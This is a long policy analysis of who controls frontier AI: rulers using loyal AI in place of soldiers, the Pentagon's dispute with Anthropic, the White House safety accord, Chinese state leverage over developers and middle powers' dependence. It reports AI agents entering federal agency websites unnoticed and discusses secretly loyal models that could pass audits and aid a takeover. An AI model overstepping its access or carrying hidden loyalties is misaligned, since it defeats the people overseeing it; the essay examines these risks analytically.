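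A ruler who replaced people with AI would still be vulnerable, because he would depend on the AI as he had once depended on them. Its builders might have made it loyal to someone else without his knowledge, and if it acted against him, he would have no human soldiers to call on.

### A company, a head of state or both

A chief executive who wanted to rule would have the best AI and the staff who understand it, but no army or legal authority. He would have to act in secret, and rivals could build similar systems. A head of state already has an army and legal authority, and can openly demand AI systems loyal to him. But he usually can't build them, and courts, a legislature and an election may constrain him.

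*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that power can concentrate in companies or in states, with similar results for individuals. The remedies differ, because people can vote a president out of office but have no such vote over a company's chief executive. They can instead stop being the company's customers, an option they do not have with a government.

An alliance between a government and an AI company would be harder to stop than either alone, because each could disable the main check on the other. The government could protect the company from competitors, and the company could help the government win elections or rule without them. 80,000 Hours warns that efforts to prevent a takeover by one can help the other take over, since officials with more control over AI companies could more easily use the companies' AI for themselves.

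Such partners would have reason to distrust each other. The executive could secretly make the machines he supplied loyal to himself, and the president could send soldiers to take over the company while he still had human soldiers. The East India Company depended on a similar bargain with the British state, which gave it a monopoly and later lent it money. The bargain lasted until Parliament decided to govern India without the company.

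## Who has the upper hand between Washington and the AI companies?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a safety agreement with President Trump at the White House on September 29, 2026. Four days earlier, Anthropic had lost an appeal against the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a national-security risk. The government can hurt AI companies in many ways, but it also wants their technology and relies on them to explain it.

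### What the government can do to a company

A government's mildest threat to a supplier is to buy from someone else, and the leading AI companies have little reason to fear it. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A year later, $200 million was about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue. A security designation is a stronger threat because it can force other companies to drop the supplier too.

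Washington has several powers over AI companies that officials can use without understanding how a model works. Export rules let officials influence where companies sell chips and build data centers. In August 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and sue, which is expensive for a company even if it wins. In an emergency, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders ahead of everyone else's.

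### What the companies have

Supervising AI companies does require that understanding, and most of the people who have it work for the companies. Segal warns that a sudden advance could therefore take governments by surprise. The government has some experts, such as the CAISI staff who test new models. But OpenAI did not notice when its agents got into the websites of two federal agencies in mid-2026. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*).

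The companies also have far more money for AI. Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on AI research outside defense in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal. The comparison is rough, since the public figure omits the military and the private one covers much besides research. But Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was about three times what Washington spent on nondefense AI research in all of fiscal 2025.

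Political influence costs these companies little. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. At its July 2026 rate, OpenAI takes in that much in under six hours. Brockman also backs Leading the Future, a committee that opposes strict AI laws and said it raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, in February 2026. These are large sums in a congressional race, but the companies are partly spending against each other.

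Amodei himself has criticized this kind of influence. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) describes a January essay in which Amodei warned that personal fortunes in the trillions would give a few people outsize political power. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

### The Pentagon dispute

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national-security work but kept its prohibitions on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

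According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave him until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The government then did much more than end a contract. Over the next few days, Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin lists these measures in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On March 6 the department ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180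 days.

Congress wrote supply-chain laws mainly to keep out equipment that an adversary could use for spying or sabotage. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk unprecedented. Hegseth relied on two such laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. It filed one challenge in Lin's court in California and the other directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, which reviews exclusions under a 2018 procurement law.

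In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of managing the military's AI supply during a war.

Anthropic won in California on August 27, when Judge Lin set aside the designation before her as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim". Thayer (2026) disagreed with the ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argued that the military can't base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

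On September 25 the appeals court upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk. The two rulings concern different laws, so the California decision doesn't put Claude back into the Pentagon's systems.

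Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

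### What a company's refusal is worth

Anthropic refused the government and still overtook OpenAI in revenue by July. It could withstand losing the Pentagon's business because it had so many other customers.

The ban on contractors could have been far more dangerous to Anthropic. Amazon and Google rent Anthropic much of its computing power, and both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If the ban had forced them to choose between the two customers, Anthropic might have lost the computing power it needs to train or run its models. That did not happen, and SpaceX, another large military contractor, has also agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic. But a government that could enforce such a ban could cripple a leading AI developer without seizing any of its property.

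Anthropic's refusal also did little to limit what the government could do with AI. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on the night Hegseth's deadline expired. Other suppliers may now be slower to object. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes the decision for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk.

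Many people outside the company supported its refusal. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. One of the fifteen came from retired senior officers and former heads of the military services, and another came from employees of OpenAI and Google speaking for themselves rather than their employers.

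Washington still has a serious argument that an elected government should not need a supplier's permission to do something lawful, and that an army has to know nobody will alter its systems during a war. But officials who want to abuse AI may also be the ones who decide what is lawful. Once AI systems replace the soldiers who might refuse an illegal order, the supplier's terms may be one of the few remaining obstacles to abuse.

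### Why several suppliers help a government

The Pentagon could afford to exclude Anthropic because other companies made models nearly as good. Suppose an agency gets work worth *V*₁ a year from its best AI system and could get *V*₂ from a rival's, after paying a cost *s* to switch. If the first supplier refuses to continue, the agency loses

*V*₁ − *V*₂ + *s*

in the first year. The supplier can demand concessions worth up to that amount before the agency does better by leaving. In the table, the best system is worth 100 and switching costs 15.

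| The agency's alternative | First-year loss if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| A rival system worth 90, not yet installed | 25 |
| A rival system worth 90, already running alongside | 10 |
| A rival system worth 30, not yet installed | 85 |

Keeping a second supplier's system running costs money every year but cuts the loss from 25 to 10. Switching costs are probably high for military systems. The Pentagon considered Claude a significant risk but allowed up to six months to remove it, and American forces were using it in Iran at the time.

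A second supplier gives the government much less leverage if the first is far ahead, as in the table's last row. If automated research gave one company a lead equal to thirty months of normal progress, the Pentagon would find it much harder to treat that company as it treated Anthropic. Having several suppliers also doesn't help if they all insist on the same terms.

A government might avoid depending on suppliers by running open-weight models on its own computers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that once a government holds a model's weights, no company can withdraw the model or change the conditions of its use. That is true of models the government already has, but it would still need somebody to build new ones.

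Grogan wrote in March that open models had reached the frontier and that spending heavily on training no longer gave a company a lasting advantage. But open models lag behind the frontier and Anthropic's revenue has grown since then, which is evidence against his view. An American agency might accept an older open model for routine work, but the best open models are mostly Chinese, and the agency would be unlikely to want to use a model trained in China to plan a war.

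Competition among AI companies protects a government from a domineering supplier, but also lets the government more easily get around a company that objects to an abuse. Officials who want to watch their political opponents, for example, need only one willing company.

### The White House commitment

The agreement Amodei signed in September is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Amodei, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI.

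The companies voluntarily agreed to set up internal controls that monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and to give staff enough authority to keep the models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Each company also agreed to hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and to have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Some of the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

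Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Görgen adds that no public authority will receive the auditors' reports. A board could learn from an audit that its company's controls had failed and still release the model without telling anyone. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee the industry but did not name its members or powers.

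The accord leaves room for later laws. Zuckerberg called it a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a largely positive step toward self-regulation. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

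None of the four steps deals with concentrated power. According to The Straits Times, the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Such an audit might catch a secret loyalty that engineers had planted, but not one that the chief executive had ordered, because the system would be working as intended.

### Captured, coerced or merging?

A government is captured when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Görgen takes roughly this view of the White House accord, writing that the accord made the companies' self-regulation state policy. The companies' donations fit that view, as does Trump's promise on the day of the signing never to stifle the growth of AI. Trump also said it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models", because they are so complex. An official who believes that has little choice but to trust the companies. Segal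 warns that companies could also preempt or limit government rules by writing their own safety standards.

Capture does not explain why the government blacklisted one of the three leading developers. The companies also want different things from the government. The day before the signing, Amodei gave the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks, while Altman has argued against stricter regulation. Trump has his own reasons to leave the industry alone. He credits AI with economic growth and describes a race with China in which there is no second place, so he might have signed the same accord without receiving any money.

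The Pentagon case is better evidence that the state can coerce the companies. Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon wanted, and the Pentagon has so far excluded the company from its systems, with the appeals court's approval. But Anthropic was alone in refusing, and if Google and OpenAI had refused the same term, Hegseth would have had to accept the restrictions, use weaker models or try to take a company's technology by force.

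Government and industry also show signs of growing together. Google, Meta and SpaceX helped sponsor the event where Trump's aides launched a government chatbot, a few hours before the signing. The payments from Nvidia and AMD give the Treasury a direct interest in their sales to China. The companies need favors only the government can grant, such as export licenses or the exemption from antitrust law that would let rivals agree on a slower pace. But "merging" is too strong a word, because the companies finance themselves, choose their own research and sue the government when they disagree with it.

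Washington's treatment of one company that defied it is best described as coercion. The rules for the whole industry look more like regulatory capture, though officials may simply agree with the companies. For now, the government has more power over any one developer than that developer has over it, but it has shown little ability to supervise them all. It would lose much of its power over a developer that pulled far ahead of the rest.

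### Could Washington take a share of the companies?

Partial nationalization would give the government part ownership of a developer, or control of part of its work, without combining all the companies into a single national project. Washington has taken stakes in companies before. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants, most of which Congress had already approved. In 2009 it became the majority owner of General Motors while rescuing it from bankruptcy.

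A financial bust or a war scare could lead Washington to take more control of AI companies. If the government thought a loss-making developer such as OpenAI was too important to fail, it could ask for shares in return for a rescue. Grogan argues that governments always end up controlling technologies that change the balance of military power. He expects AI to split permanently into a commercial branch and a classified one with its own data and rules. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" suggests that officials want more control, though they tried to get it through a contract.

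Price is the main obstacle to Washington buying a stake in a healthy AI company. Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion before its share sale, so a tenth of it would have cost more than $200 billion, about sixty times what Washington spends in a year on AI research outside defense. The government couldn't seize the shares without paying, because the Constitution requires fair compensation for property it takes. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without Congress's approval. A war over AI might persuade Congress to approve a seizure, but the company's researchers could still resign.

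The government is therefore unlikely to take a large stake in a healthy developer, but a small stake in a failing one is quite possible. It is even more likely to run classified models on its own computers, since this requires no purchase of shares and the Pentagon already uses commercial models on secret networks. This would also give officials more control over the models. A shareholder with 10 percent of a company can't order its engineers to retrain a model, but an agency can retrain one without the company's permission if it has its own copy of the weights, its own compute and a few people who know how to train models.

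## How does the Chinese state direct its AI companies?

Private shareholders own most of China's leading AI developers. The state has small stakes in some of them, but it influences them mainly by deciding what content their public services may produce, which foreign deals the companies may make and whether their best engineers may leave the country.

### Who owns the developers

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has raised money from much of Chinese industry while keeping control of the company. He led its first funding round himself in June 2026, as Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The second round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. State investors such as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life supplied 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in the first round.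 These figures come from *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (智东西), which draws on The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

The state's share of the company is much smaller than its share of the round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites registration records showing that the second-round investors together hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. The state holds just under 5 percent of the company.

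Alibaba trades on the New York and Hong Kong stock exchanges. Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, in the same week as a smaller rival, MiniMax. Moonshot is a private start-up in which Alibaba bought a large stake in 2024. ByteDance is also private, and its owners include American investment firms.

### Content rules

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to make its output fit "socialist core values". According to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), the internet regulator reportedly has each developer prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model answers safely. The developer also needs a list of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology or criticism of the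 Party. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989.

In September 2026 the same regulator was also investigating whether the developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

### State money, special shares and Party committees

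A small state stake in a company can come with unusual rights. In April 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. Chinese officials call this kind of stake a special management share.

The national AI fund has something similar at DeepSeek. In DeepSeek's first funding round, all the other investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang held, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless the company went public sooner. The fund was exempt from these terms. Liang still controls the company, but the fund kept voting rights on its 1 billion yuan investment, while Tencent gave them up on 10 billion.

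Chinese law also requires companies to let Communist Party members organize inside them. In April 2018, after regulators shut down ByteDance's popular joke-sharing app, the founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized for straying from socialist core values and promised to strengthen the Party's work in the company. ByteDance's Party committee had existed for years without preventing the offense. Such committees may help officials pass on instructions and gather information, but in this case the company changed its behavior because of the regulator's order.

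### Chips and data centers

The state has more influence over computing power, because it finances much of China's chip industry and owns the telecom companies that run many of the data centers. The latest national chip fund is $47.5 billion, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips.

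Private developers still want Nvidia's chips. While DeepSeek was raising its second round, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partly for that reason.

### Foreign deals and travel

Beijing tightened its control over deals and staff in 2026. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In June the government issued broad rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology or data. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials were investigating Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad.

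China's travel limits used to apply mainly to university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정 [Jeong], 2026). Since early 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have also needed permission to go abroad. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that on September 15 the government announced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security. The rules can keep engineers and company founders in the country, according to *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026). By the end of September, officials had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed permission to leave.

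In the United States, by contrast, an engineer who objects to a project can quit and work elsewhere, and that freedom is one of the checks on American companies.

### Military-civil fusion

Segal writes that China has spent a decade on a plan called military-civil fusion, which gives the armed forces faster access to technologies with both civilian and military uses. Clear cases involving the frontier developers are hard to find. In January 2025 the U.S. Commerce Department restricted exports to Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, saying it was helping to modernize China's military. The company rejected the accusation.

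A month later the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so this doesn't show that the company took orders from the army. The best evidence that the government expects military use is its draft export rules of October 2026. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the rules would ban exports of core technology for AI agents that serve national defense.

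Unlike Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon, no leading Chinese developer has publicly refused the Chinese army anything. Such a refusal might never become public, though, and the army may not need to ask developers, because it can run open-weight models on its own machines.

### Is the Party in command?

Segal sees "little question" that it is, though he grants that the companies' interests and the state's don't always overlap. The Party can stop almost anything a company does. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had criticized the regulators in a speech the month before.

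It is less clear that the Party decides what the companies try to build. The government's "AI+" plan focuses on using AI, and aims for AI agents, devices and applications to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. But Liang and Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, say their goal is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Manus's founders sold their company to an American rival, and officials intervened only afterward.

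The companies may also have some say in the rules. In July the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on the most advanced models. One source told Reuters that officials had discussed making any leak of proprietary AI technology a national-security offense and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) describes the talks as a consultation. The draft export rules that followed in October were milder, leaving most AI technology free to export. Officials want Chinese AI to sell abroad anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the companies' lobbying mattered.

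Local governments want AI jobs and prestige for their own cities, which helps keep more developers in business than a national plan might. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Z.ai, a Beijing company.

Beijing can steer business to chosen companies when it wants to. Goujon and colleagues cite reports that it had telecom companies reserve at least 70 percent of their equipment purchases for Huawei and ZTE when 4G networks arrived, and over 90 percent for 5G. Beijing has not done this for AI models. I think the Party has a veto over AI companies but does not direct them day to day, though it could start doing so fairly quickly.

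### Why do Chinese developers publish their weights?

Scarce chips are one reason Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights. A company that sells access to its model has to run it for every customer, on chips it could have used to train its next model. If it publishes the weights instead, users run the model on their own chips.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that DeepSeek's success showed other start-ups how much attention an open release could attract from investors and recruits. Users of Alibaba's open models might become customers of its cloud business. Outsiders also improve open models for free by finding faults, adapting the models to new tasks and getting them to run on cheaper hardware, and the developer can use whatever they publish. The government benefits when foreign companies build on Chinese technology and when free models undercut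 the prices of American ones.

Open weights bring in little money, however. Goujon and colleagues report that some Chinese developers now use licenses that require commercial users with revenue above a threshold to negotiate a separate agreement. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai also keep some of their models closed.

### Could Beijing stop it?

Webster has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so officials must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doesn't expect them to block releases for fear that dissidents will use the models. Running the most capable models can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who used one to organize against the Party would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor what users write.

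He thinks hacking is a more likely trigger. American and British evaluators found Kimi K3 well below the frontier in computer security, so its release is weak evidence of how Chinese officials would treat a model as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos. They may have to decide soon, since scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026.

China's official position has moved back and forth this year. In May a group of legal experts proposed a system in which developers could release basic models after a simple filing but would have to keep the most sensitive ones private or inside China. In a July speech, Xi Jinping, China's leader, endorsed open source and also called for security and "controllability".

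The draft rules of October 16 would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would also simplify licensing for open-source exports and exempt technology that is already public. From the same day, companies had to register some technology transfers abroad. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had won state approval for global use of their models, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). MiniMax's registration covers some models it hasn't released yet, according to Cailian Press's (财联社) *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Officials cannot recall a model's weights once they are public, but the procedure gives them a chance to block the model before then. Having a clear procedure may also reassure foreign customers, as an analyst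 quoted by Cailian Press expects.

Supervision of open releases increased in 2026, but China did not substantially move away from them. If it does, the companies may start the change themselves. The draft rules exempt access through apps, websites and APIs, which also earns more than giving a model away, so a developer with enough chips to serve its customers would have good reasons to keep its best model closed.

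### Do American export controls concentrate Chinese AI?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which has led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. Moonshot, for example, used a technique in Kimi K3 that reportedly makes training about 25 percent more efficient for less than 2 percent extra computing. Liang told investors in May that the largest American models use 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers were limited to tens of billions.

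The shortage of chips may also keep Chinese developers evenly matched. Leading American companies try to outspend one another, which raises the cost of staying at the front, but no Chinese developer can buy enough chips to pull far ahead of the others. If DeepSeek spent its entire second funding round on B300 servers at 19 million yuan each, it would get about 5,550 servers, or 44,000 chips. At prices outside China, the same money would buy more than 220,000 chips. If one B300 counts as two and a half H100s, 44,000 of them equal about 110,000 H100s, less than a tenth of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

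At least four Chinese developers are close in ability, which fits this explanation. But they also publish their models and can learn from one another's, so they might be just as close without the controls.

High chip prices, however, favor companies that can raise billions. Liang also said that researchers prefer to work where they can run more experiments, so a developer with more chips attracts better people and its advantage grows. Companies have rented servers abroad to get around the shortage, but that is getting harder. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes American license conditions that require chip exporters to identify their customers' users in China and show how those customers will prevent unauthorized remote access.

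The more Chinese developers depend on Chinese chips, the more it matters who decides which companies get them. Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027, or over 6 million if everything went well, though a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could hold output below either figure. DeepSeek's connections to its new shareholders could be worth more to it than their money, because they include the memory maker CXMT, two state telecom companies with data centers, and SMIC, the state-owned company that makes China's most advanced chips.

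So far the controls have probably done more to spread Chinese AI than to concentrate it. I expect that to reverse as Chinese chips replace foreign ones, because a few suppliers under state influence could then decide which developers can keep competing.

### Who could use a Chinese oligopoly to hold power?

An American company that wanted political power would have to take it from an elected government, or share it with a president who had bypassed Congress and the courts. In China, the Party already controls the army, the police, the courts and the news media. A founder who challenged the Party would have very little protection, however good his AI was. The Party's leaders, above all its general secretary, are best placed to use Chinese AI to hold power.

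Like any ruler, China's leader still needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. If he tried to replace them with loyal AI, he would not first have to win an election or satisfy an independent court. Most Chinese citizens would have to rely on protest or on divisions within the Party to resist, while some Americans facing a similar attempt would have legal means, at least at the start.

The number of companies would also matter less in China than in the United States. Three rival developers would give the public little protection, because all three would have to obey the same Party orders. The ruler might prefer three to one, since no founder would then be indispensable and he could have each company's engineers inspect the others' models.

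He would need that inspection because he would depend on engineers he can't easily supervise. Travel bans keep them in the country but don't make them loyal. The tens of thousands of test questions check what a model says about the Party, and a model secretly loyal to someone else could answer them all correctly.

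## What happens to countries with no leading AI company?

Washington and Beijing can both put pressure on the leading AI developers because most of the companies' staff and computers are on their territory. Other governments have much less power over the companies and little to replace them with. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent, which leaves a tenth for everyone else. (These shares go by where the machines are, so they differ from estimates of who owns the chips.)

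Many governments now talk about AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it relies on. The debate is mostly about "middle powers" such as France, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, which have money or industry but no leading AI company.

### How dependence works

When a ministry in Jakarta uses Claude or ChatGPT, the model runs on an American company's computers. The company can refuse the ministry's requests at any time, and the US government can order it to do so.

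The company can also charge more. Suppose a country pays $4 billion a year for an American model that does work worth $20 billion. The best alternative would do work worth $15 billion for $1 billion, but switching would cost $3 billion, leaving the country with a net gain of $11 billion in the first year. The company could therefore raise its price to $9 billion before the country would gain more that year by switching. Rival American companies would normally undercut that price, but they couldn't if Washington demanded a share of all their foreign sales, as it did with Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales to China.

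The supplier can also see what its customers are doing. Anthropic keeps the data of customers who use its Fable model for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Since 2018, American law has let the authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. A Microsoft executive told French senators in June 2025 that he could not guarantee the company would never hand over French public data without France's consent.

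Finally, foreign users get whatever refusals and views the developer trained into the model. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, won't discuss Tiananmen Square even with a user in Nairobi. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). He may have meant only that Fable was secure, but foreign customers have no say in what US interests are.

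### Cut-offs in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped sales of AI chips to most countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Israel. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. In July 2025 Microsoft stopped serving Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the service within days.

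The most serious case so far began on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* explains that the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it would otherwise have had to sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

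The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. But it said the flaws it had seen Fable find with this method were minor, and that other public models could find them too. it-daily's *Between outrage and political pressure* traces the order's legal basis to a category of controlled technology created by the January 2025 rule that the administration had said it would not enforce.

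Washington lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). It had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that the White House had begun choosing who could use the newest models, which the companies had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. America's allies were frustrated about access at that month's NATO summit, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

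Even Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards, lost some of its access. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, gives the stated reason as "Because they're American companies". By October 11 the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that Washington has not published its framework for new models, so it is unclear whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

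These cut-offs were short, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. The stated reason was security, and there is no sign that Washington was seeking concessions from any country. But in August 2025 Trump did threaten to use chips for that purpose, saying he would restrict chip exports to countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies.

### Building a domestic developer

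The June shutdown set off a worldwide rush for sovereign AI, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The European Commission had presented a package on technological sovereignty only days earlier. Electron Libre, a French news site, commented that Europe has plenty of plans and rhetoric but lacks the technological results to end its dependence.

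These sums are small by the leading developers' standards. The table compares some of these sums with Anthropic's compute, using the company's bill of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and the 1.19 million H100-equivalents it was using at the end of 2025. The table counts each new chip as two and a half H100s.

| Plan | Size | Compared with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| India's national AI program, 2024 | About $1.25 billion over five years | 12 days of spending |
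| Funding round of the French developer Mistral, 2025 | €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) | 18 days of spending |
| Japan's public support for chips and AI to fiscal 2030 | ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) | 20 months of spending |
| Nvidia chips planned for South Korea, 2025 | 260,000 chips | 55 percent of its compute |
| Up to five EU "gigafactories", announced in 2025 | About 100,000 chips each | 105 percent of its compute |

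The comparison makes the national plans look better than they are. Much of Japan's money is for chip factories, and most of South Korea's chips are for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai, which want them largely for manufacturing. The five European sites together would match what one American company was already using in 2025.

A domestic developer doesn't have to match the leading companies to be useful, though. Chinese companies have stayed six or seven months behind American ones with far less compute, and a Korean or European company that did the same would give its government a fallback that no foreign official could switch off. Such a company would still need talent, years of steady funding and, probably, American chips.

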